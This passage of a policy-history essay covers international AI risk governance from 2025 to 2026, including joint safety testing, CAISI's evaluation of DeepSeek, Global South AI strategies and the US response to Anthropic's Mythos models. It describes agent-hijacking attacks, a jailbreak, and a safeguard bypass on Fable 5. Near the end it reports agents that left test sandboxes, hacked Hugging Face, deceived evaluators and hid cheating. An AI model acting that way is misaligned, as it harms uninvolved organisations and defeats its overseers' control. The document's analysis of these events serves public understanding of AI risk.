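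The United States did not back the second edition. Bengio said American officials had commented on drafts but declined to sign the final version. The Commerce Department, which was named in the first edition, did not explain why. The first edition had come out nine days after Trump took office, so its American support dated mostly from the Biden administration.

The refusal is therefore weak evidence that American officials disputed the science. They may have objected to the findings, but they were also leaving other international bodies and agreements, including the World Health Organization. The practical loss was small because anyone in Washington could still read the report, but American officials gave up a convenient way to show other governments which findings they accepted.

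Chinese state media, by contrast, welcomed the new edition. China Daily stressed that the edition highlighted TC260's framework and the voluntary safety commitments of 17 Chinese companies. A government has more reason to tell its public that a report is reliable when the report presents it as a contributor.

### Tests among friends

The network of AI institutes that met in San Francisco in November 2024 began to run joint tests. Singapore coordinated an exercise in which members tested two models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. They tried to get the models to help with crimes or reveal private information, and had both people and another AI model judge the answers. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. The automated judge was sometimes wrong, so the testers still needed people who spoke each language.

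The members later tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive data and hacking. Much of what they learned was about method, because small differences in how each team set up a test could change the result. It is better to find such problems before a government relies on a test in a dispute.

These evaluations were fully shared, but among governments that mostly trusted each other, and China was not a member. The members also dropped "safety" from the group's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. NIST reports that the network published a list of good practices and unsolved questions in evaluation, and that the British and American institutes continued to work together. A technical group like this can survive a political dispute over what to call the danger, because its members can agree on how to measure something without agreeing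 on how much it matters.

### An American test of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It used 19 sets of test questions and tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other US agencies.

The most serious findings in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concerned security. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent follow them instead of its user's. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran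 malicious software and stole passwords.

CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model then complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Small differences in method are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use for similar performance and repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that "American AI dominates". The Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Department, which is responsible for American trade, was now telling customers around the world not to buy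 a competitor's product. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January.

A Chinese official could reasonably see such a test as a weapon in a trade dispute. CAISI chose the questions without China, kept some of them private and put a price comparison next to the security findings. The measure of political narratives would look especially hostile. Zhang and colleagues explain that a company offering a chatbot to the public must show that the chatbot upholds "core socialist values" to pass the Chinese government's own assessment. An answer that helps a model pass that assessment could therefore count against it in CAISI's test.

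The security results could still be right. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so Chinese engineers can download the models CAISI tested and repeat the public parts of the evaluation, though not the private parts. CAISI could have made its findings more persuasive in China by publishing the security tests separately from the material on prices and politics, with enough detail for others to rerun them.

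Chinese testers were also finding dangers in Chinese models. In November 2025 CAICT, the state-linked institute, reported on 15 code-writing models from DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, and judged two of the models high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could use a model to produce complete attack code. American officials had long asked a similar question about weapons. CAICT's researchers had studied risk assessment methods from the EU, Britain and major AI developers, and were now using a comparable measure on Chinese models.

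## 2018 to 2026: how Global South governments describe AI risk

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate and no institute that could repeat the tests CAISI and CAICT ran in 2025. People in their countries mostly use AI that foreign companies built. "Global South" loosely refers to the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, whose governments differ in their views of AI risk. India is developing its own models, Brazil's Senate has passed a bill that resembles the EU's AI Act, and most African states have no AI strategy. But in their documents, these governments express a common fear that AI will arrive late, on somebody else's terms, or not at all, which gets little space in American and European documents.

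### The African Union's list

African ministers adopted the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. The strategy deals mainly with development in areas such as farming, health and education, but it also includes a long list of risks. The first is environmental, because data centres use a lot of electricity and need fresh water that some regions lack. The ethical risks include bias, breaches of privacy, job losses, a wider gap between men and women, and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. The strategy also lists exclusion, which it calls "the AI divide", and dependence on technology developed outside Africa, which it says could undermine national sovereignty.

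The drafters dealt with most kinds of misuse in a separate section on safety. They listed cyberattacks, fraud, child abuse images, illegal surveillance and fake media that erode trust in government, and credited the list in a footnote to an annex of the British discussion paper for the Bletchley summit. That paper also covered loss of control, but the African drafters didn't mention it in their list of risks or their section on safety. They came closest in a passage on military AI, which describes what could happen if a system wrongly predicts an attack. One side may go on alert, the other may do the same, and each will then seem to confirm the other's fears.

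The drafters may have thought loss of control was remote, or they may have read only the annex. They borrowed their list of threats, so it is weak evidence that African officials had assessed those threats themselves. The passage on weapons in China's first framework has the same weakness. However, the drafters asked the African Union's executive to commission African-led research on short-, medium- and long-term risks.

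### India mentions loss of control

India's government policy institute, NITI Aayog, published a national AI strategy in 2018 under the slogan "AI for All", which officials still use. In November 2025 the government issued AI governance guidelines, written by a committee it had appointed that July.

Officials have stressed different dangers when presenting these guidelines. The foreword to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) mentions deepfakes, misinformation, biased algorithms and threats to national security. In December the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press office, gave examples such as discrimination, exclusion and lack of transparency. The bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from February, has a longer list that includes cyberattacks, deepfakes aimed at women, market concentration and "loss of control over AI systems". The committee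 had therefore considered loss of control, but officials did not put it first when explaining the guidelines to the public.

The committee recommended compulsory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors to reduce this risk. This would let operators at an Indian power station step in if the AI there behaved dangerously, but they could do nothing about a model that had escaped its developer's control abroad. The committee also adopted "innovation over restraint" as one of its seven principles, meaning that it would put responsible innovation ahead of caution, other things being equal.

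India's 2025 AI Governance Guidelines recommended that the country develop its own way of assessing AI risk, based on evidence of actual harm, and set up a national database of AI incidents. The database should help officials find out who is suffering from fraud or deepfakes. It would be much less useful for a danger that has not yet occurred, such as a serious loss of control.

### Brazil's unfinished law

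The Brazilian Senate approved an AI bill on 10 December 2024, after senators proposed almost 200 amendments in committee. Brasil de Fato (2024) reports that the bill sorts AI systems by their effects on human life and fundamental rights and sets different rules for each level of risk. This is close to the European approach.

Most of the bill's prohibited uses that El Venezolano News lists involve ethical harms or misuse. The bill would bar governments from scoring citizens on their social behaviour to decide who gets public services, and would bar anyone from using AI to predict crimes from people's personality traits. It would also prohibit systems that manipulate people into harming themselves or others, AI used to produce child abuse material, and autonomous weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention.

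The ban on autonomous weapons concerns people deliberately handing a decision to a machine, so it doesn't address loss of control. The original bill, *PL 2338/2023* (2023), does include a principle of precaution against "systemic risks" from unintended uses and unforeseen effects. A regulator could read that wording as covering loss of control, but it doesn't describe that risk.

None of this is law yet. The Senate sent the bill to the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, in March 2025 (Senado Federal). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said that deputies were still drafting their text and needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The vote was then postponed until after the elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). The bill was still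 in the Chamber in November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) described its requirement that AI developers pay copyright holders. The Senate's vote shows what senators were willing to support, but no Brazilian company has yet had to bear the cost of complying with the bill.

### BRICS and the fear of a few owners

When he hosted the 2025 BRICS summit, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, emphasised a different danger, that AI could become "a privilege for the few" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). BRICS is a group of 11 emerging economies that includes China, India, Russia and South Africa.

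In their statement on AI, the BRICS leaders discussed misuse such as fraud, cyberattacks and fake videos that could cause unrest. They also worried about bias, lost jobs and people relying on AI so much that they stop thinking for themselves. But they wrote far more about access. They claimed that every country has a right to develop and regulate AI, and warned that technical standards could keep developing countries out of the market.

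The leaders also discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people at most intellectual work. They feared a few owners would use it to create "new forms of technological dependence", whereas Western researchers often discuss AGI together with loss of control. The leaders said humans should have "ultimate authority and oversight", but did not describe how a system might escape it.

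China and India both signed the statement, although Chinese specialists had already warned about loss of control and Indian officials would do so within months. The statement therefore shows what the members could agree on and is poor evidence that any one of them dismissed the danger. It also represents some Southeast Asian views, because Indonesia is a member and Malaysia endorsed it as a partner country, as D'Auria reports.

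### Thirteen African strategies compared

The African Union's strategy may not reflect what its members think. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, published in July 2026, Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan compared 35 speeches, press releases and public statements made from 2023 to 2026 by ten African governments and the African Union. They also studied the union's strategy and national strategies or policy frameworks from 13 countries (12 according to their introduction).

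Iluobe and Selvan considered using software to sort the texts by topic, but the documents were too few and too varied, so they read each one in full and graded it by judgement. They assessed each strategy's tone, emphasis on development, attention to safety, and specificity about institutions and enforcement. They sorted governments' speeches and statements into three groups according to how they balanced growth against risk.

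They also distinguished "proximate" risks from "structural" ones. Proximate risks come from AI already in use and include disinformation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. Structural risks are longer-term and include the concentration of power, the weakening of democracy, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people.

All 13 strategies got the top grade for emphasis on development, but their attention to safety varied widely.

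| Safety grade of the strategy | Countries, with the safety grade of their speeches and statements where studied |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco (high), Nigeria (medium) |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia (low), Ghana (medium), Kenya (medium to high), Rwanda (medium) |
| Medium | South Africa (medium to high) |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire (low), Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia (low) |

Of the ten governments, Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda mostly used their speeches and statements to promote development. Kenya, Morocco and South Africa put more weight on regulation and ethics, and Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda were in between.

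Ethiopia has the largest gap between its strategy and what its leaders say in public. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI." The people who draft a strategy may know more about the risks than the politicians who promote it, or they may be writing for a different audience. A researcher who read only the strategy would be misled about the government's priorities.

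National strategies also differ in detail. Nigeria's includes a formal method for assessing and classifying risks. Kenya's warns about job losses, the power of large online platforms and "data colonialism", the idea that foreign companies extract value from a country's data much as colonial powers extracted raw materials.

Iluobe and Selvan conclude that African governments focus mostly on near-term AI risks. The documents largely omit the institutions, monitoring systems and commitments to international coordination needed for longer-term risks. Even where governments write about safety, Iluobe and Selvan think the governments probably promise more than their institutions can deliver.

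The grades are a rough guide at best. The 35 speeches and statements average about three per government or organisation, so a single speech could change a grade. The authors also give each strategy one safety grade, although they had planned to separate proximate from structural risks. Morocco's high grade therefore doesn't show how much its officials wrote about each kind of risk.

The study also doesn't count how often loss of control comes up. It groups loss of control with technological dependence, which it says gets little attention. That claim is hard to reconcile with Kenya's worries about data colonialism or the African Union's about sovereignty. The study is good evidence that African governments put growth first, but weaker evidence about which long-term dangers they take seriously.

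### Is it rational to put growth first?

Iluobe and Selvan consider one defence of these priorities, the argument that AI safety is a luxury good, which people buy only after meeting more basic needs. On this view, a government short of doctors, teachers and electricity has good reason to spend money on those before studying an uncertain danger.

The defence is even stronger for a country that buys AI but does not build it. Its officials cannot change how an American or Chinese company trains a model, and if a foreign institute tests the model and publishes the results, they can read them for free. The country's few engineers might do more good by checking whether a medical chatbot understands local languages.

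Iluobe and Selvan reply that many of the harms have already occurred. During Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips and automated social media accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions. In 2025 OpenAI reported attempts to use generative AI to influence Ghana's presidential election. Iluobe and Selvan also argue that technology companies influence which problems governments see as urgent, so neglect of safety may partly reflect those companies' priorities.

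Waiting also has drawbacks, because once a government has signed contracts, built data centres and adopted foreign standards, it will find them hard to replace. Meanwhile, other countries are making the rules. Africa accounts for less than 0.5 percent of the world's production of machine learning and large language models, and only one African country belongs to the international network of AI institutes.

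Governments also cannot always rely on foreign tests. Iluobe and Selvan cite research by Ireri and colleagues, who found that safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African conditions. The network's joint exercise also found that safeguards were generally weaker outside English. A model that seems safe in London could therefore be easier to misuse in Nairobi. Some results will also stay secret, such as those from the US government's classified process for testing hacking ability.

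These replies are convincing about misuse and ethical harms, because local tests can find problems that foreign tests miss, and local regulators can act on them. They are less convincing about loss of control. If an American company lost control of a model, an African country could suffer badly, but the country's own research would do little to prevent that. Its government could still ask for a say in the tests and early access to the results. That would cost far less than building a laboratory, so a shortage of money is a poor reason not to ask.

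### Delhi and the UN panel

India gave these governments more prominence in February 2026 by hosting the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. The series began at Bletchley Park, and this was its first summit in a developing country. The Indian government used it to promote its guidelines and its aim of expanding the use of AI in farming, health care and education.

The UN gave developing countries a more permanent role in reviewing the evidence through its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members come from all five UN regions. The chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

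The panel published its first report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings. The panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. It also found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The report documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots that flatter their users.

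A UN body whose members come from every region addressed fears about exclusion and fears about control in one report. The report described the AI divide as a lack of both access to the technology and influence over its development. The chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The question of whether to recommend policies had also divided the UN's fallout committee in 1958.

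Officials and experts who met to discuss the summer's summits saw growing agreement about AI risks, partly because the panel and the International AI Safety Report raise many of the same issues. But Bengio helped to lead both, so this overlap is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were fully independent.

### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The panel presented its report at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues call the Dialogue the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members, along with companies, researchers and campaigners.

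The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. This is consistent with the African documents, but the result doesn't separate rich governments from poor ones.

The United States sent only working-level officials. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Guterres called for a worldwide system of AI governance, guaranteed access for developing countries and controls on autonomous weapons.

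Several people at the later expert meeting saw the Geneva session as the first real opportunity for Global South governments to influence worldwide AI governance. Others thought the discussion was too abstract. The opportunity may be brief, because the UN has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The scientific panel has a three-year term.

### Joining China's organisation or America's

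China offered developing countries another forum. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, and a year later 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials presented it as a partnership rather than an exclusive club, meant to help countries build their own AI and narrow the "intelligence gap".

Participants in the expert meeting said that no Western government and few African ones had signed up to the Chinese-led organisation. The low African uptake is surprising because the organisation promises what African strategies ask for. The participants thought the organisation was more about appearances than clear commitments, and said China had helped other countries more by releasing open-weight models. They spoke anonymously at an event organised by American and European researchers, so they may not be neutral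 judges of a Chinese project.

At a UN technology summit in Geneva that month, CAICT, the Chinese institute that had tested the country's code-writing models, invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation skills and test questions. Such a scheme could give developing countries tests in their own languages, if they had a say in the questions and could check the results.

The United States was also seeking partners. In June it and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of AI-led growth. Ten new partners, including Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan, joined Pax Silica, the US initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Neither the United States nor China was asking developing countries to put catastrophic risks first.

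Many members of Pax Silica also wanted reassurance that they could keep using the best American models. The US government had just held back Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic, without giving its partners a say. For governments that had long warned about depending on foreign AI, this was strong evidence of the risk.

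## April to June 2026: tests of AI hacking ability and the change in US policy

Fable 5, which the US government withheld from its partners in June 2026, was one of a family of models that had worried American officials since April. On 7 April Anthropic announced the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it had no plans to release the model to the public because it was so good at breaking into computers. Eight weeks later President Trump, who had begun his term by revoking Biden's AI order, signed an order on testing such models. This is the clearest case so far in which evidence about AI seems to have changed a government's policy.

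### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. For nearly all of the flaws that Anthropic described in detail, the model worked without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

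Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, all American, including Apple and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were meant to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

Anthropic has commercial reasons to make its model sound powerful, so it matters which of its claims outsiders could check. It published technical details of some flaws that developers had already repaired. For many other flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check that it produces the same hash. A match proves that Anthropic knew about the flaw in April, but not that the model found it, and does not show how often the model failed.

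### What the testers measured

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on the model. In a capture-the-flag challenge, which tests a few skills in isolation, a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden item. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to complete a long chain of steps. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. A second, "Cooling Tower", includes industrial equipment.

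The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results from May for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own trials on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks developed mainly by university researchers.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
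|---|---|---|
| Expert-level challenges | 73 percent success | No model could complete one before April 2025 |
| The Last Ones, first version tested | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Claude Opus 4.6: never finished; 16 steps on average |
| The Last Ones, newer version | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts | GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, newer version | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts | No model had finished it before |
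| ExploitGym | 157 successes | Claude Opus 4.6: 15 |

Each version had only ten attempts, so chance could easily explain the difference between three completions and six. Chance is much less likely to explain the tenfold gap on ExploitGym.

The institute also estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. In a year, the length would grow to about 2.8 times its starting value at the first rate and 5.9 times at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were ahead of both trends, but the institute could not say how far ahead because its tests had become too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

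The ranges were also easier targets than a real bank, because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them, but the institute could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

The research group Epoch AI later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests and estimated that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but they had probably also spent far more on looking. The model's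 findings in curl, a heavily checked piece of software, were one minor flaw and four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools.

### From alarm to an order

American officials reacted before the British institute had published anything. On 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned bank chiefs to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Much of the reporting on what happened next relies on anonymous sources, but White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed this meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The Miami Herald's *Treasury warns of AI cybersecurity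 threat to your bank account* reports that Bessent spoke of "a step change in the power of one large language model" and expected other companies to follow.

Later in April, Vice President Vance told the heads of the largest AI companies that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) partly attributes his alarm to a White House briefing. It is not clear what evidence the briefing relied on. Officials also asked Anthropic to delay giving Mythos to more organisations.

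The administration disagreed about what to do next. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reports that days later CAISI's staff had to take the announcement off the web without being told why. On 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), Hassett suggested that companies might release future models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (the FDA approves medicines in the United States). Colleagues quickly played this down, and Hassett then said that nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy.

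The order Trump was due to sign on 21 May would have let developers volunteer their models to the government for up to 90 days. He cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, saying he feared for America's lead. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had talked the White House out of it. Musk denied this, as did Zuckerberg's company, Meta, according to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026). Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said instead that the signing was postponed because several chief executives could not attend.

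Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable changes: the new text shortened the 90-day period to 30 days and formally included the commerce secretary among the officials to consult. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, writes that Sacks may have won a delay but that Trump then signed "practically the same document".

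### Which dangers the order names

*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the 30 days as a period before companies release a model more widely. But in the Federal Register text, the 30 days end on the date the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The order sets no waiting period before public release.

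Nearly all the dangers it names are attacks on computers or theft of technology. Trump told agencies to harden information systems "against external threats" and to protect American inventions from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". He wanted better defences for "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", which is close to the list Vance had given the company heads. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

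The order does not mention bias, privacy or unemployment. It also leaves out biological and chemical weapons, which the White House had included in its 2025 Action Plan. The order does not discuss models acting against their operators' wishes either. The closest passage concerns people "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data", where the criminal is the person using the agent.

Officials could also have treated the tests as some evidence about loss of control. UK AISI had watched Mythos Preview carry out long attacks by itself when told to, and a system with that skill would be harder to contain if it ever acted without instructions. The tests don't show that the model was inclined to disobey. In the order, Trump instead treated hacking ability as a tool that criminals or foreign adversaries could use to attack, and that agencies, hospitals and banks could use to defend themselves.

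### Two models withdrawn

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected defenders of important systems. The administration had tried and failed to prevent the release, according to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under export-control law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the company now needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not quickly check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an order stating that it did not authorise mandatory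 licensing.

By Anthropic's account, the evidence behind the letter was thin. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how an attacker could use one. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company then gave the same task to other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including much weaker ones and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the controls kept nothing from attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and outsiders had only its account of the evidence because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*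 points out, the government published neither its letter nor its reasons.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic added a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, judged both extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls, citing a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Both models became available again on 1 July.

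CAISI's tests may have persuaded him to lift the controls. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with its testers, and computing power for their research, and he may have lifted the controls in exchange for these promises.

### How far the tests explain the change

Of the three signs that a government has changed its mind, new official text is the easiest to find here. But the White House had already named cyberattacks in the Action Plan a year earlier, so the order gave an old danger higher priority. The institutional change is real but hard to measure. Trump created a clearinghouse and a classified testing process without providing new money, and many details of the process were still confidential in August (Tucker, 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*). The order's binding duties fell on federal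 agencies. The letter of 12 June bound only one developer, Anthropic, for 18 days.

The timing suggests that news about Mythos caused the change. Officials named the model when they explained their worries, and their measures addressed the ability that testers had measured. But the first meeting with the banks took place on the day of the announcement, so Anthropic's own account, and perhaps private briefings, must have persuaded officials initially. The British results may have made that account harder to dismiss as advertising.

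Lobbying is a good explanation for the order's weaker terms. AI companies and Sacks had warned that 90 days was too long, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. But lobbying does not explain why a White House hostile to regulation drafted an order at all. Although Anthropic had long pressed for federal rules and welcomed this order, its earlier lobbying had not moved the administration, and the company was in a public feud with the Pentagon at the time.

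Both sides cited rivalry with China. Sacks told Fox Business that Chinese models would have advanced hacking skills within about six months, so America should strengthen its systems now. Trump gave the same rivalry as his reason for postponing the order. Until April, officials had mostly used the rivalry, which was already years old, to argue for fewer rules.

Officials may also have worried about relying on one company. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and some observers suspected that the June letter singled it out. That suspicion fits the letter better than the order, which covers every developer. The government later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners too (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). By then UK AISI had concluded from GPT-5.5's performance that these hacking skills came from general progress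 in AI and were not unique to Mythos (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*).

Domestic politics is the most serious rival explanation, because some of the political changes came before the news of Mythos. Sacks left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, and Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, took over AI policy. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans* also cites a Pew survey in which half of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, finds considerable support for regulation among Trump's own followers. Bessent and Wiles were probably more willing to listen to warnings. But an order written to please uneasy voters would surely have addressed jobs or children, and this one is almost entirely about hacking.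 News of Mythos best explains when the government acted and which danger it chose to address.

### Governments without the model

Britain had early access to the model, and its testers' findings fitted what the government already believed. UK AISI advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep logs, and began building harder tests with active defenders. The first White House plan for checking models followed the British approach, according to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026).

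EU law already required developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of cyberattacks, but the EU had to ask Anthropic to help get European banks tested. In mid-May, European governments were still seeking access to Mythos for their own security tests. The US government had access to the model but no comparable law.

The news became a possible subject for diplomacy between the US and China. Ramkumar and colleagues report that the two governments were considering official talks on AI risk before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Chinese officials issued their own warning about Mythos later in the year. In the meantime, China could not test Mythos as CAISI had tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, because Anthropic kept the weights private and chose who could use the model. The main public evidence came from an American company and an institute run by a close American ally, so a suspicious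 official in Beijing had good reason to discount it.

Governments elsewhere could read the same success rates, but could not use them to work out whether their own hospitals would withstand an attack. That would require using the model to test copies of the hospitals' systems. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Anthropic widened its programme from about 50 organisations in early June, but the letter of 12 June then barred all foreign nationals from the new models. Read literally, that included the British testers who had helped to probe Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. When Mythos 5 came back, American organisations got it first, and foreign partners were still waiting at the end of June. Their governments could install the fixes that Mythos had made possible, but could not check for themselves how large the danger was.

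## July to December 2026: models leave their test environments and official texts respond

In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview attacked simulated networks at the request of British testers. In the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each reported that their models had left closed test environments without being asked to, and some of the models then broke into other organisations' computers (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026). In the best-known case, in July, 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). In August, researchers said that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had also left a test environment, though it did not try to enter anyone else's systems.

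These incidents came closer to loss of control than the 2025 database deletion did, because the models acted outside their instructions against people who had nothing to do with the test. But they did not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because the companies kept control of their models afterwards.

Unlike the Mythos tests, the incidents also provided evidence that some models would attack without being told to. But outsiders do not know how many other runs ended normally, so they cannot work out from the incidents how often models misbehave, as they could from an evaluation that found, say, misbehaviour in three runs out of 1,000.

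News of the incidents reached official bodies quickly. The Chinese broadcaster 青州广电 reported in *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026) that the UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief reviewing the OpenAI case on 21 September. The panel described an agent that had entered another company's systems, deceived its evaluators and tried to hide its cheating.

### Two tests of Kimi K3

Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity firm, tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 using software published by Britain's AI Security Institute. Press reports were unclear about who had run the test. The Straits Times wrote in September that the model had bypassed "a British AI Security Institute testing sandbox", which could suggest that the British government ran it. (A sandbox is a closed computing environment for testing software safely.) A finding by the British government against a Chinese model would carry diplomatic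 weight that a private firm's finding does not.

The British institute did test Kimi K3, but with its American counterpart and for a different purpose. On 23 July the two published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks in which a model learns of a flaw in some software and must write a working attack on it. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives these results:

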